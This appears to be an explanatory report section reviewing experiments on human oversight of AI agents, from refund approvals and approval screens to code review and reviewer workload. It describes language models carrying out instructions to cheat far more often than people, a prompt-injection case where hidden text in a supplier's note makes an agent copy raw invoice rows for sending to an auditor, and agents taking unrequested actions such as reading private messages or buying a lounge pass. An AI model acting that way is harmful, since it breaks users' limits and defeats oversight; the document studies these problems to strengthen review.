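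Forecasters regularly learn whether they were right. The support manager gets similar feedback on wrong refunds, so it is reasonable to judge her by how many there are. But she might go years without a serious leak of customer data even if she takes no precautions, so her boss has to judge her handling of rare harms by the precautions she takes. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment on managerial decisions, accountability raised people's confidence in their predictions regardless of accuracy.

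These experiments held the person doing the task accountable. They didn't test what most companies do, which is to name a manager who answers for an agent she doesn't operate minute by minute.

### What people ask a machine to do

A manager also influences an agent through the goals she sets. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls. Higher reports paid more, up to 6 cents a roll, so lying was profitable. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

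| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The likely explanation is that the dial let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

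The dial is a fair model of a manager who tells the refund agent to keep costs down and doesn't ask how. The agent could do so by refusing customers who are entitled to refunds, without the manager ever telling it to cheat. But the experiment is a poor guide to how many managers would give such an instruction. The participants were playing for at most 60 cents and had no customers or colleagues to face. Most managers also instruct agents in writing, and when 390 other people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% asked for any cheating. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person.

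The bigger difference was that language models obeyed more often than people. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a clerk whose boss tells her to reject valid claims might refuse or complain, and a company loses that check when an AI agent takes over her job.

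Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' obedience most by adding an explicit prohibition to the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness worked less well. So a manager who sets a cost target should also write down what the agent may not do to reach it, and someone who doesn't benefit from the target should read both.

### Approving an agent's actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

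In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can tell that the request is forbidden only by knowing where the file's contents came from. The harm comes from the chain of actions, as with the two $180 refunds on one order.

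Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
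| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers took 16 seconds on the ordinary prompt, about as long as the clerk with 200 refunds an hour has for each one, and approved more than half of the forbidden requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence probably helped too, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance. The fuller screens also raised the volunteers' ratings of their workload from 27 to about 44 on a 100-point scale.

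Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Hossain and colleagues separately tested a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and uses this to block actions automatically. With one agent, it cut the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. The retailer could similarly have the payments tool reject any refund that would bring total refunds on an order above its price. For refunds that still need a clerk's approval, the screen should state the result, such as "this brings refunds on an $18 order to $180".

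In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people oversaw an agent on manipulative websites. Hossain and colleagues cite this research as showing that oversight helps people avoid the manipulation but narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

### Reviewing AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers missed most of the faults planted in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%).

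In 79% of the cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when a task is beyond their ability. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though they presumably spent part of the extra time on the repair.

Skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This mildly supports senior sign-off of the kind in Amazon's disputed rule, but only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners.

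A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Seeing their own results may have had a longer effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the rise, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort.

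Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision. Some saw it labelled as human-written and others as AI-written. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but that the label had no statistically supported effect.

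This result seems to conflict with a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, in which 61% said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Perhaps developers do this at work but had little reason to in a short experiment. In a smaller laboratory study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 28 students did check some things more thoroughly when they knew that a model had written the code. For now, a rule that makes engineers split complicated changes into simple ones looks more useful than a rule based on whether a person or a model wrote them.

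*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) found that explanatory comments changed how much AI-written code programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. The experiment didn't measure how well programmers detected faults, so it doesn't show that comments improve reviews.

### Two signatures

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the share that at least one of them catches is

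1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

A second reviewer would cut the share of missed faults from 30% to 9% if the two reviewers miss faults independently. If they always miss the same faults, the share stays at 30%.

Two reviewers will almost inevitably miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved one hidden fault in 8% of cases and another in 75%. Suppose half of a team's faults are like the first and half like the second. One reviewer would catch about 42% on average, and the independence formula would give 66% for two. But the pair would catch only about 55%, because the second reviewer is also likely to miss the hard faults.

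Reviewers may also relax because somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. If each reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 45%, the pair catches about 70%, the same as one careful reviewer alone.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same kind of simulator. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and having a second person made no significant difference. If two people had watched independently and each had missed 31%, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large.

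The second student also had a set of multiplication problems to do, which makes the experiment more like office work, where reviewers have other tasks. But the students in each pair worked side by side, and only one of them pressed the buttons. Two engineers who review a change separately, without seeing each other's verdict, might do better. They would probably do better still with different jobs. For example, one could read the new instructions while the other examines a sample of the refunds those instructions produced.

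Skitka also found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Reviewing everything or only what matters

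A busy team soon runs out of reviewers. If agents propose 200 changes a day and a senior engineer needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes

200 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours a day

Requiring a second approval would double that time. AI-written changes may need even more, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In a randomised trial inside a company, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened reviews by 5.5%. The effect disappeared when the team hid the patches until reviewers asked for them.

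Suppose the team has only five hours of senior time a day. It can spend 90 seconds on each of the 200 changes, or 15 minutes on each of the 20 that could spend money, expose personal data or do something irreversible. Assume that ten of the 200 changes are faulty, with one of the ten among those 20, and that a reviewer catches 70% of faults in 15 minutes but only 20% in 90 seconds.

| Policy | Serious faults missed per day | Minor faults missed per day |
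|---|---|---|
| A quick look at all 200 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| A full review of 20 | 0.3 | 9.0 |

The selective policy misses more faults in total, but it is still better if a serious fault does more than 3.6 times as much damage as a minor one. Most teams would put the ratio far higher. The 20% figure is a guess, but a reviewer with 90 seconds can't do much more than check that the tests passed.

One argument for approving everything is that sorting is difficult. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a language model sorted agents' tools by consequence, and its mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that a user's rules should have blocked. If the team misfiled serious changes that often, it would miss 0.4 serious faults a day, still only half as many as it would miss with the quick look. But sorting each step separately can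 also miss an action chain, as with the invoice file, and a team that has never run an agent may not know which changes are serious.

Yan also provides the best experimental evidence for requiring approval of every action. In the main study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

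A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, so few went ahead because of a rule alone. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. It isn't clear why people with rules were more lenient, and part of the group joined after random assignment had ended. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already taken care of safety.

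This result counts against selective approval in which people mostly choose to be asked, but not against firm limits, since every "never" rule worked. Approving 18 actions in one short session is also very different from approving 2,700 refunds a day. A blanket approval rule doesn't protect users who switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

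Blanket review is therefore reasonable when there are few changes. Reviewing ten a day takes two and a half hours and is simpler than arguing about categories. It also makes sense in the first weeks of a new agent, when nobody yet knows which errors to expect. After that, the retailer should probably set firm limits in the payments tool, fully review changes that are costly or irreversible, and check a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the sorting still works, much as the approval audits Singapore recommends would show whether reviewers are paying attention.

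### Outside the laboratory

The laboratory sessions were short, about 11 minutes in Yan's study and 20 in that of Hossain and colleagues, so neither shows what happens hours into a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. An engineer who reviews changes between meetings will probably do worse than the figures here suggest.

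Experiments also contain far more faults than ordinary work. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were forbidden. But if the refund agent is wrong 2% of the time, a clerk sees 49 good refunds for every bad one and learns that clicking "approve" is nearly always right.

Career incentives could make reviewers more careful or less. A professional who might lose her job over a bad release has more reason to be careful than a student earning course credit. But a reviewer who delays a colleague's work annoys someone immediately, and a fault she misses may never be traced to her. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

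The main reason to expect reviewers to do better at work than in experiments is that they know the material. Someone who has handled the shop's orders for years would probably notice a $180 refund for a mug, while a volunteer in an experiment has never seen the price list. But this knowledge only helps if engineers look at the changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub and found that another person had formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. For people who run fleets of agents, the share was below 30%.

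A manager can better estimate her own team's catch rate by planting faults. The retailer could add 50 wrong refunds to the clerks' queue over a month and block them in the payments tool so that no money leaves. If the clerks catch 35, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. She should tell them beforehand that some refunds will be tests and that nobody will get into trouble for missing one, or she will mainly learn how they behave when they feel watched.
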